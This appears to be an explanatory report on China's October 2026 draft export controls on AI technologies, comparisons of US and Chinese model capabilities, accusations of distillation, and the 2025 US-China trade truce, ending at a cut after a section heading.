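# China's October 2026 draft AI export controls and the US-China rivalry and dialogue on AI

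## What did China propose in October 2026?

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in artificial intelligence. The draft revises the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which China first issued in 2001 and has changed several times since. The public had until 15 November to comment, but since 16 October firms have had to register certain transfers of these technologies with MOFCOM before making them.

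Chinese companies offer some of the world's strongest AI models for free download and sell foreign customers access to other models, so Chinese export controls on AI affect developers and businesses outside China. Only the month before the proposal, Beijing and Washington had set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

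### Export controls and AI models

An export control is a rule by which a government forbids the transfer of something to other countries, or allows it only with a licence. Weapons and goods with military uses are the classic objects. Governments control knowledge as well, because a foreign factory that has the drawings and the process settings no longer needs to buy the product. A Chinese order on rare earths, MOFCOM's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025), gives an idea of what "technology" means here: design drawings, process specifications and parameters, machining programs, simulation data. (That order rests on China's Export Control Law. The catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law and on separate regulations for trade in technology.)

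A company can export technology without shipping anything, such as by emailing a file or licensing a patent to a foreign partner. For the registration duty, MOFCOM also counts a change of ownership as an export if it gives a foreign buyer control of technology that physically stays in China.

The catalogue has two lists. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 edition as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), the first covers technologies that must stay in China without exception. The second, far longer list covers technologies that firms may export only within certain restrictions. Firms must apply for a licence to export a restricted technology, and other Chinese laws and regulations govern how officials decide on the application.

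An exported AI model is mostly a file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model's output fits the training data. Weights are also called parameters, and their number is a rough measure of a model's size; the largest models have trillions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, modify it and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it.

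An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), written for the US Congress, distinguishes these from fully open-source models, which also come with code and training data. Many Chinese developers keep their models open to win users, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

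A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell use of the model. A customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the developer's servers run the model and send back the answer. This is called API access, after the "application programming interface" through which the two programs communicate. Chatbot websites and phone apps work similarly. The customer never receives the weights, and the developer can cut off access at any time.

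Governments differ on whether such use counts as an export. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered the American developer Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone, according to Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser in Lawfare. Washington had dropped those controls by early July, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. The US order restricted foreigners' mere access to the models, whereas China's draft does not treat such access as something to control and concentrates on the technology itself.

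### What the draft would control

The two ministries' announcement covers 23 entries in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (MOFCOM, 2026). An annex lists the entries. Exports would be prohibited under 14 of the 40 entries and restricted under the other 26, according to answers from MOFCOM's spokesperson published the same afternoon in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (CCTV News, 2026).

The draft includes 17 entries outside AI, which show that the ministries were not writing an AI law. In solar power, it would prohibit the export of production technology for panels made with perovskite, a newer material that can raise a cell's efficiency. It would also restrict exports of engineering for polysilicon plants whose lines make 30,000 tonnes a year or more. The solar entries also cover key machines that embody the listed technology. In biomedicine, the draft would prohibit the export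 of pathogen-handling technology and of certain cell and gene therapy platforms, though Chinese firms could still license those platforms to foreign partners.

**Models.** Two of the draft's tests for AI models concern their training data. The draft would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and restrict the export of those trained on its "important data". Both terms come from China's 2021 Data Security Law, under which core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy or major public interests, and important data is a broader, less sensitive class. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes an analyst who refers to "core large models" and "important large models", but the adjectives describe the data, not the models. The state-media commentary account Yuyuan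 Tantian points out in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that a small model would also fall under the rule if its developer had trained it on such data.

A separate entry restricts the core technology of very large or very capable models, whatever their data. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, lists three thresholds, and meeting any one of them is enough:

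- at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) of computation;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability at a world-leading level, meaning a place in the global top ten.

Yuyuan Tantian gives the same three figures. For the many large models that activate only a small part of their parameters at a time, the parameter count is the threshold that matters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model that used all of its 2 trillion parameters on every token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 8 trillion tokens. A model with 2 trillion parameters in total but only 50 billion active would need more than 300 trillion tokens.

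The top-ten test is harder to apply because Rong names no ranking or benchmark for it, and a model's place in the top ten can change whenever a rival releases a new one. A developer therefore can't be sure before release whether its new model will make the top ten. Only the two numerical thresholds spare companies from guessing where regulators will draw the line, though Yuyuan Tantian praises all the thresholds for this.

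Rong also assesses which current models the entry would cover. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, below the 2 trillion threshold, but Rong counts it among the world's top ten models, which would be enough by itself. Of the four, Rong singles out ERNIE 5.0 as exposed because Baidu keeps its weights closed. The open versions of the other three fall under an exemption for technology that is already public.

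**Agents.** An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, rather than only answering as a chatbot does. The draft would restrict agent technology that exceeds set performance levels. According to Rong, technology is restricted if it meets any one of the first three rows below, while the last row is a separate entry whose conditions must all be met.

| Capability | Level at which the draft would restrict it |
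|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of 20 or more sub-tasks, with at least 80% accuracy in the splitting and 90% success on the sub-tasks |
| Cooperation between agents | Runs 60 or more agents at once, in no more than twice a single agent's time, with at least 85% consistency |
| Use of tools | Handles 200 or more outside tools, picks the right one at least 90% of the time, and succeeds at least 90% of the time when combining three or more |
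| Fast decisions in changing situations | Decides 20 or more steps deep or runs 10 or more agents; reacts within 200 milliseconds while controlling 10 or more units; beats 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks |

Twenty steps is a low threshold for an agent in late 2026, so coverage will depend a good deal on how officials measure the percentages. Rong expects that the office and productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu could fall under the first group if their makers moved the technology abroad. The entry on fast decisions is aimed at military uses, but it may also cover the game-playing systems that Tencent and NetEase have built. Companies could still sell the games abroad without restriction, but not export the decision engines behind them.

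The draft would prohibit the export of high-performing agents that specially or mainly serve critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work.

**Computing clusters and chips.** Training a large model takes thousands of AI chips working as one machine. The draft would restrict the know-how for building such machines with 10,000 or more accelerator cards. It covers high-speed links between chips and methods for scheduling traffic among them, keeping a training run going when parts fail, and combining different makes of chip. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete computing centre of that size to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code that manages one.

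The chip entries cover designs for AI processors, flash memory and working memory that rely on advanced packaging, which means placing several pieces of silicon side by side on a shared base (2.5-dimensional) or stacking them (3-dimensional). Such packaging lets a chipmaker bring memory closer to the processor and gain speed without shrinking the transistors. Rong mentions manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below among the criteria and considers the threshold rather low, because it covers designs by Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, the AI-chip maker Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT. The rule does not cover finished chips or products in general.

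**Hacking tools and information processing.** The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict the export of AI-assisted methods for finding security flaws in software. Defenders look for flaws to repair them, which may be why these methods would be restricted rather than prohibited, though the spokesperson gave no reason. Global Times reports that the draft would also restrict voiceprint recognition, which identifies people by their voices.

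### What stays free, and what gets an easy licence

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the test for any business a Chinese AI company does abroad is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Applied case by case, the test gives the following results for business with restricted AI technology.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells API access, runs a website or app, or offers online software to users abroad | Outside the technology-export rules |
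| Puts a lightweight version of a model on users' own devices | Outside the rules |
| Passes on technology that open-source release or academic papers have already made public | Outside the rules |
| Releases AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or a similar easing |
| Builds and runs its own computing centre abroad | Automatic licence or a similar easing |
| Has its chips manufactured abroad, does joint research with foreign resources, or takes part in setting international standards | Automatic licence or a similar easing |
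| Deploys a restricted model abroad on its own cloud | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Deploys a restricted model locally abroad in other ways, for instance on a customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The spokesperson said the automatic licence would in most cases let a company export as soon as it had filed. China also promises easier treatment for technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing initiated, need for joint projects.

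The exemption in the top row protects the ordinary overseas business of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. A programmer in Jakarta who pays to use a Chinese model through its API would notice no change. But the spokesperson worded the exemption to cover restricted models, and the answers don't make clear whether foreign customers could use a prohibited model, one trained on core data, through an API.

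A bank in the same city that wanted to run a restricted model on its own machines, perhaps to keep its customers' data on site, could download the model's weights freely if the developer had already published them. Otherwise, the developer would need a licence to deliver them.

### Would a first open release need a licence?

Two rows in the table could apply to the next very large Chinese open-weight model, with different results. The rules exclude technology that has *already* entered the public domain. But they list making AI technology open source among the exports that get an automatic licence, so open-sourcing a model would still be an export under the rules.

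The two provisions together most likely mean that a developer would need an automatic licence to publish a model above the thresholds for the first time, and that nobody would need one to share it afterwards. If first releases were already exempt as public technology, easing the licence requirement for them would have been pointless.

Companies' behaviour under the interim registration rule fits that reading. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, reported on 23 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had registered after the announcement and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. So registration delayed them by a week at most. However, the report was meant to show that the rules were harmless, and it does not name the models.

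The spokesperson mentioned "automatic licensing and other" easings but did not say whether officials could refuse or delay an application, or what a developer would have to disclose in it. The easings would not help with prohibited models, so a developer that had trained a model on core data could not publish its weights at all. Yuyuan Tantian, which spoke to two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who had taken part in discussions of the draft, reported that companies now care more about whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

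### What already binds

Everything described so far is a proposal, except the duty to register. Under the ministries' announcement, anyone who exports one of the 40 listed technologies must first register on a MOFCOM website. The duty began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It applies in these cases:

- the exporter transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
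- the exporter licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of technology in China changes to a foreign party;
- MOFCOM expressly requires registration in some other case.

The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. Exporters must state on the form who they and the recipient are, where the technology is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. They must decide for themselves whether their technology falls under the annex, which for the top-ten test means making the guess described above. For solar power, the duty extends to the listed machines.

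Registration is a duty to inform MOFCOM, and the announcement contains no waiting period or procedure for the ministry to approve or reject a registered transfer. It also makes no distinction between the two classes, so for now a technology that the draft would prohibit needs the same registration as one that it would restrict, unless another law or the existing catalogue already prevents the transfer. Registration lets the ministry see who is sending what to whom before it settles the final text. The spokesperson gave this as one purpose, along with guarding against risky exports in the meantime.

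Press coverage did not clearly distinguish the proposal from law. Much of the Chinese discussion used the label "AI ban", which is inaccurate because the rules are a draft and most of the 40 entries would allow exports with a licence.

### MOFCOM's stated aims

The spokesperson said the revision was a routine part of managing technology trade and was not aimed at any particular country, region or entity. Technologies are removed from the catalogue as well as added, the spokesperson said, and the ministries would keep removing those that were no longer advanced. The spokesperson also said that other major economies already controlled exports in these fields and that China had consulted international practice.

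The spokesperson said safety was the first consideration on AI. Malicious-code technology of the kind on the list could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, the spokesperson said, and would endanger China and others if non-state groups or hostile actors obtained it. The government wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The spokesperson gave openness as the second consideration, saying that the easings for open-source release and joint research were meant to support an open ecosystem and that most AI technology could still be exported freely. The spokesperson also said China favoured dialogue and cooperation with other countries, on the basis of equality and mutual respect, about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

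MOFCOM also said it had listened to industry before publishing the draft. AsiaOne reported that by July, officials had talked to companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. The published draft does not restrict API access.

### Where the draft stands in December 2026

On 29 October, two weeks into the comment period, EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) still described the controls as proposed and only the registration duty as in force. The comment period ended on 15 November. As of early December, it is unconfirmed whether the ministries have published the comments or adopted a final text.

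MOFCOM released the previous revision for comment on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. The ministries issued the final version on 15 July, and it took effect the same day under MOFCOM's *关于调整发布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2025). At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect in late April 2027. This estimate rests on only one precedent, and the ministries may feel more or less pressure to finish this time because the 2025 revision had no interim registration. If they again make the final text effective on publication, companies will need a licence to export above the final thresholds as soon as those thresholds are published.

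## Who leads in AI, and what does each country depend on?

American companies make the most capable AI models. On most broad tests in 2026, the best Chinese models trailed them by roughly four to eight months, with a smaller gap on everyday coding and office tasks and a larger one on hard mathematics. But Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and American businesses have begun building products on these Chinese models. American developers have far more private money and computing power, so Chinese developers have had to get more out of fewer chips. The two governments disagree about how much of the Chinese developers' success came from engineering and how much from copying the answers of American models.

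### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into an index from 0 to 100. On 17 July 2026 it scored Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 57, third in the world behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were about level with Kimi K3. On a test of longer office tasks, Kimi K3 had a rating of 1668, against 1760 for Fable 5. If the ratings work as they do in chess, Fable 5 would win about 63 of 100 comparisons with Kimi K3.

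The research group Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) use item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so a success on a hard task is stronger evidence of capability than a success on an easy one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used 15 benchmarks and 35 models. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if the weaker model solves half the tasks, the stronger one solves about 91%. Epoch's version also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

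Analysts measure how many months a Chinese model trails by finding when an American model first reached the same level. CAISI found GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro further behind. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, compared only hacking skills. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the gap for Kimi K3 on both Artificial Analysis's and Epoch's scales in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

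| Source | Chinese model | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Overall capability |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 | Overall capability |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 | Overall capability |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | Hacking |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Epoch's scale, preliminary |
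| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |

### Why the estimates differ

The last two rows of the table are about the same model, so the difference between them comes from the choice of tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and the index ignores how hard each benchmark is. The analyst therefore treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Moonshot's own results have a similar slant. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but 24 of those tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking or advanced research mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

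Easy tests also hide differences. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show almost no gap in school mathematics and a very large one in some software work. (All figures are percentages, and Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations.)

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
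| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing reported software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Turning known flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

PortBench deserves particular weight because CAISI has never published the tasks, so no developer can have trained on them. But CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, and it tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability.

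Press reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7%, and in October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3%. These percentages depend on where a scale starts, so a small one does not necessarily mean that the two countries are nearly equal. On Epoch's scale, scaling01 estimates Kimi K3 at about 155.5 and gives Fable 5 a score of 160, which is also a difference of about 3%. Yet American developers had reached Kimi K3's level more than four months before its release.

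The estimates in months above all measure how long ago American developers were where Chinese developers are now. Another measure is how long China will take to reach today's American level. In July, scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and estimated that they would match Mythos Preview almost nine months after its announcement in April. Either way, counting from release dates understates the gap somewhat, because Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it.

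That forecast may have been too slow, at least for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 far behind in July. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Mythos Preview was announced.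 The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published this comparison in a joint report and concluded that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. The committees were arguing for tougher policy, and the comparison came from a competitor of Z.ai, but CAISI's parent agency also judged the model the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date.

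Observers disagree about how the overall gap will change. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

### Money, chips, energy and researchers

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion into AI in China, The Next Web reports, citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. This 23-to-1 ratio exaggerates the difference in resources because it leaves out public money. Chinese developers also draw on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, as the House committees point out. Stanford counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance,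 report finds* (2026).

Epoch's data on individual models illustrate the difference in computing power. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Alibaba used about 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, released that September. By these estimates, the American model took about 33 times as much computation, yet Epoch scored it only about two points higher, at 147.4 against 145.3. Epoch labels both computing figures "speculative". Analysts usually calculate such figures by multiplying active parameters by training tokens by six, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, and companies seldom publish all of those numbers. Epoch is more confident in its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of its Grok 4 figure.

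Computing power also matters after training, because a company with more chips can serve more customers and run more agents and experiments at once. Benchmarks test one copy of a model at a time, so they don't measure this advantage.

National totals are harder to establish than figures for single models. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese companies have bought Nvidia chips through smugglers and shell companies and trained models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Counting legal chip sales to China would therefore miss the smuggled chips, and counting only the chips in China would miss those its companies use abroad.

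The alternative is Chinese-made chips, especially Huawei's. Their quality and supply depend heavily on the machines that print circuits onto silicon. China's chipmakers can't buy the most advanced ones, the extreme ultraviolet machines made by the Dutch company ASML, and Asia Times reports that they have turned to second-hand machines of an older type. Older machines can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra step takes time and can cause defects. Even with a good chip design, Huawei therefore isn't guaranteed a large supply of good chips.

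China is ahead in energy infrastructure, which data centres need in large amounts, and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's summary of the Stanford index. China also accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings and 23.2% of AI publications. Patents are a weak guide to the quality of research, but Caixin Global reports that China also produces 41% of the top papers. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89%, which matters because American laboratories have long recruited abroad.

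Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, argued in June that the country's strength lies in its many factories and cost-conscious business owners, and that having the largest model was never its main advantage. Zhu predicted that the firms installing AI in industry would earn more than those making the models. If Zhu is right, a lag of half a year matters less to China's economy than in hacking or military uses, where the better system may win outright.

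### How widely do people abroad use Chinese models?

The largest open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the draft's threshold of 2 trillion. Kimi K3 uses only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, for each token, so an estimated 50 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. This reduces computation but not memory, because all the experts must be ready for use. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold. Running Kimi K3 well therefore requires a rack of expensive chips, even though anyone can download it.

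Chinese open models had little Western competition in July. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* found that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were the only open models to score above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, and that the best open model from outside China, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38. Counterpoint's explanation is that the leading American laboratories earn their money from subscriptions and API access, and releasing model weights for free would undercut both.

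The House committees found that companies across the American economy, from start-ups to the Fortune 500, widely use Chinese open-weight models. In a seven-month investigation, they collected documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Companies cited the models' low cost, freedom to customise and performance close to that of the best American systems. The committees also found much of the use hard to trace, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that doesn't mention where the model came from.

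That makes both common measures of adoption unreliable. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers, and usage shares on an online marketplace leave out companies that run models on their own machines. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, for example, its staff downloaded the weights and ran them on the agency's own cloud servers, so none of that use passed through Z.ai.

Price is part of the appeal of Chinese models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in the evaluator Arena's comparison of text answers. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, found that American models cost up to 17 times as much as comparable Chinese ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. That figure comes from a Chinese translation of the report on the website Huxiu. But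 list prices can mislead, because companies charge by the token and some models need many more tokens to finish a task. Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than the American models, according to scaling01, and in September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models worse than American ones on both cost and performance.

Washington worries about dependence on Chinese AI. *Red Lines* argues that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over foreign users. The House committees cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described a strategy of exporting cheaply and then building lasting ties to Chinese technology. The committees also note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company that holds a copy of a model's weights can keep using that version under its existing licence whatever Beijing decides, but it depends on China for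 the next version.

### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over Chinese companies doing it with American models, against the owners' terms of use and through accounts that hide who is asking.

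American developers made the first detailed accusations. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House select committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. In an April memo reported by WYSU (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026).

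The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations", and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They also called distillation the core of the companies' AI development.

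Beijing rejects these accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander" and said that China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. The Chinese government called the September accusation "groundless", according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), which quotes no reply from the accused companies.

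Large-scale distillation probably took place, because Anthropic's figures are specific and a developer can see which accounts send it unusual traffic. The claim that distillation was the core of Chinese development is much harder to support. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models and the skills allegedly copied, but not the accounts or traffic that would let outsiders check. Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025, and most of the other models on it also came out after R1's first release in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but the advisory doesn't distinguish between versions.

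The agencies' claim that Moonshot used significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 raises a similar problem. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 37 days before Kimi K3 appeared, and the US order of 12 June took it off the market for part of that time. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly to build a model of 2.8 trillion parameters from the start. The copied text would also be a small share of the training data, because it would amount to billions of tokens and developers train large models on trillions. It could still be valuable in the final stages, when a model learns to reason and use tools.

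The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the accusation. Public versions of the American models have safeguards against many hacking requests, so a company that relied on their answers would pick up little of that skill. Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking. Z.ai's rapid progress in the same field a few weeks later suggests that Chinese developers can acquire such skills even when American companies try to withhold them. According to scaling01, other explanations for China's fast progress include that it is generally easier to follow a path someone else has found and that developers train their models for well-known benchmarks. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much each factor contributed.

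### What each country has to withhold

Washington's strongest leverage over China is still the supply of chips. Chinese developers have shown they can train good models with much less computation, but they keep looking for foreign chips, and China's chipmakers can't yet buy the machines that would make those chips easier to replace. The United States can also deny access to its best models, which would make distillation harder.

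Two years ago a Chinese ban on exporting AI models would have done little harm to foreign users. Now American companies build products on Chinese weights, and in July the best open model from outside China scored far lower than the top Chinese one. A shortage of chips has also led Chinese engineers to develop methods that others might want. The draft would restrict exports of one such method, getting different makes of chip to work together in one large cluster. Beijing's leverage is still modest, because customers could switch to American models that are better on most tests, if they were willing to pay more and give up running the model themselves.

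## What was the trade truce, and why was it said to be fraying?

The trade truce was an agreement between Washington and Beijing in late 2025 to suspend, mostly for one year, tariffs and export controls they had already announced. China also promised to buy American soybeans. In September 2026 they extended the truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027. China did not bring back the controls it had suspended, but it was slow to deliver rare earths and to make most of the farm purchases. Both governments also kept adding restrictions in areas that the published terms did not cover, including the AI export controls China drafted in October.

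### How a tariff dispute became a dispute over export controls

The 2025 dispute was at first mainly about tariffs. On 2 April the United States announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, and China matched it. Two further American increases added 91 percentage points, and China matched those too. In Geneva in May, negotiators cancelled the 91 points and suspended 24 of the original 34 for 90 days, leaving each side with a 10% tariff. In August they extended the suspension by another 90 days. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing who advises MOFCOM, gives this chronology in Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*.

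Export controls became part of the negotiations within weeks. In late May, Washington blocked shipments of ethane to China and told three makers of chip-design software to stop serving Chinese customers. Foreign media described this as pressure on Beijing to speed up exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the strong magnets in motors and weapons. In London in June, China agreed to review and approve export licences for qualified applicants, and the United States agreed to lift several of its own restrictions. Cui thinks this was probably the first time Washington had made concessions to China on export controls, which it had always treated as a national security matter that was not open to negotiation. The London agreement set the precedent for a trade deal that covered both tariffs and export controls.

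The calm ended on 12 September, two days before another round of talks in Madrid, when the US Commerce Department put 23 Chinese companies on its Entity List. American exporters need a licence to supply foreign parties on that list. The next day, China opened two trade investigations into American chips and chip policy. The US listed 11 more Chinese entities just after the talks, and MOFCOM imposed penalties on six American entities on 25 September.

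### The 50% rule and China's answer

On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, extended its restrictions to any company in which one or more parties on the Entity List, or on a separate list of military end users, held a combined stake of at least 50%. If one listed firm owned 30% of a supplier and another owned 25%, for example, the supplier would be restricted even if it was on neither list itself. By Cui's estimate, the rule raised the number of restricted Chinese entities from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Some American companies stopped trading with Chinese partners because they could not work out who owned those partners.

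MOFCOM replied on 9 October with seven notices:

- four put superhard materials, more of the rare earths, rare-earth equipment and raw materials, and lithium batteries and graphite under export control from 8 November;
- one restricted rare-earth technology immediately;
- one barred 14 American entities from trade with China and investment there;
- one, Notice 61, applied China's rare-earth controls to goods in other countries.

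Notice 61 alarmed Washington most. It covered foreign-made products that contained certain Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology, and it had its own 50% ownership rule. A European factory could therefore have needed Beijing's permission to sell magnets containing Chinese rare earths to a customer in another country. China's regulations already allowed such extraterritorial controls, but MOFCOM had never imposed them.

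American officials said the notices came without warning. Cui replies that Washington had taken about 20 new measures against China since Madrid, and that the United States has claimed authority over some foreign-made goods since 1959. Cui is right about the order of events, but besides copying the 50% rule, the Chinese notices also added whole classes of materials and applied in third countries. MOFCOM had probably prepared much of this in advance, since ten days is very little time to write seven detailed notices.

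### What each side agreed to suspend

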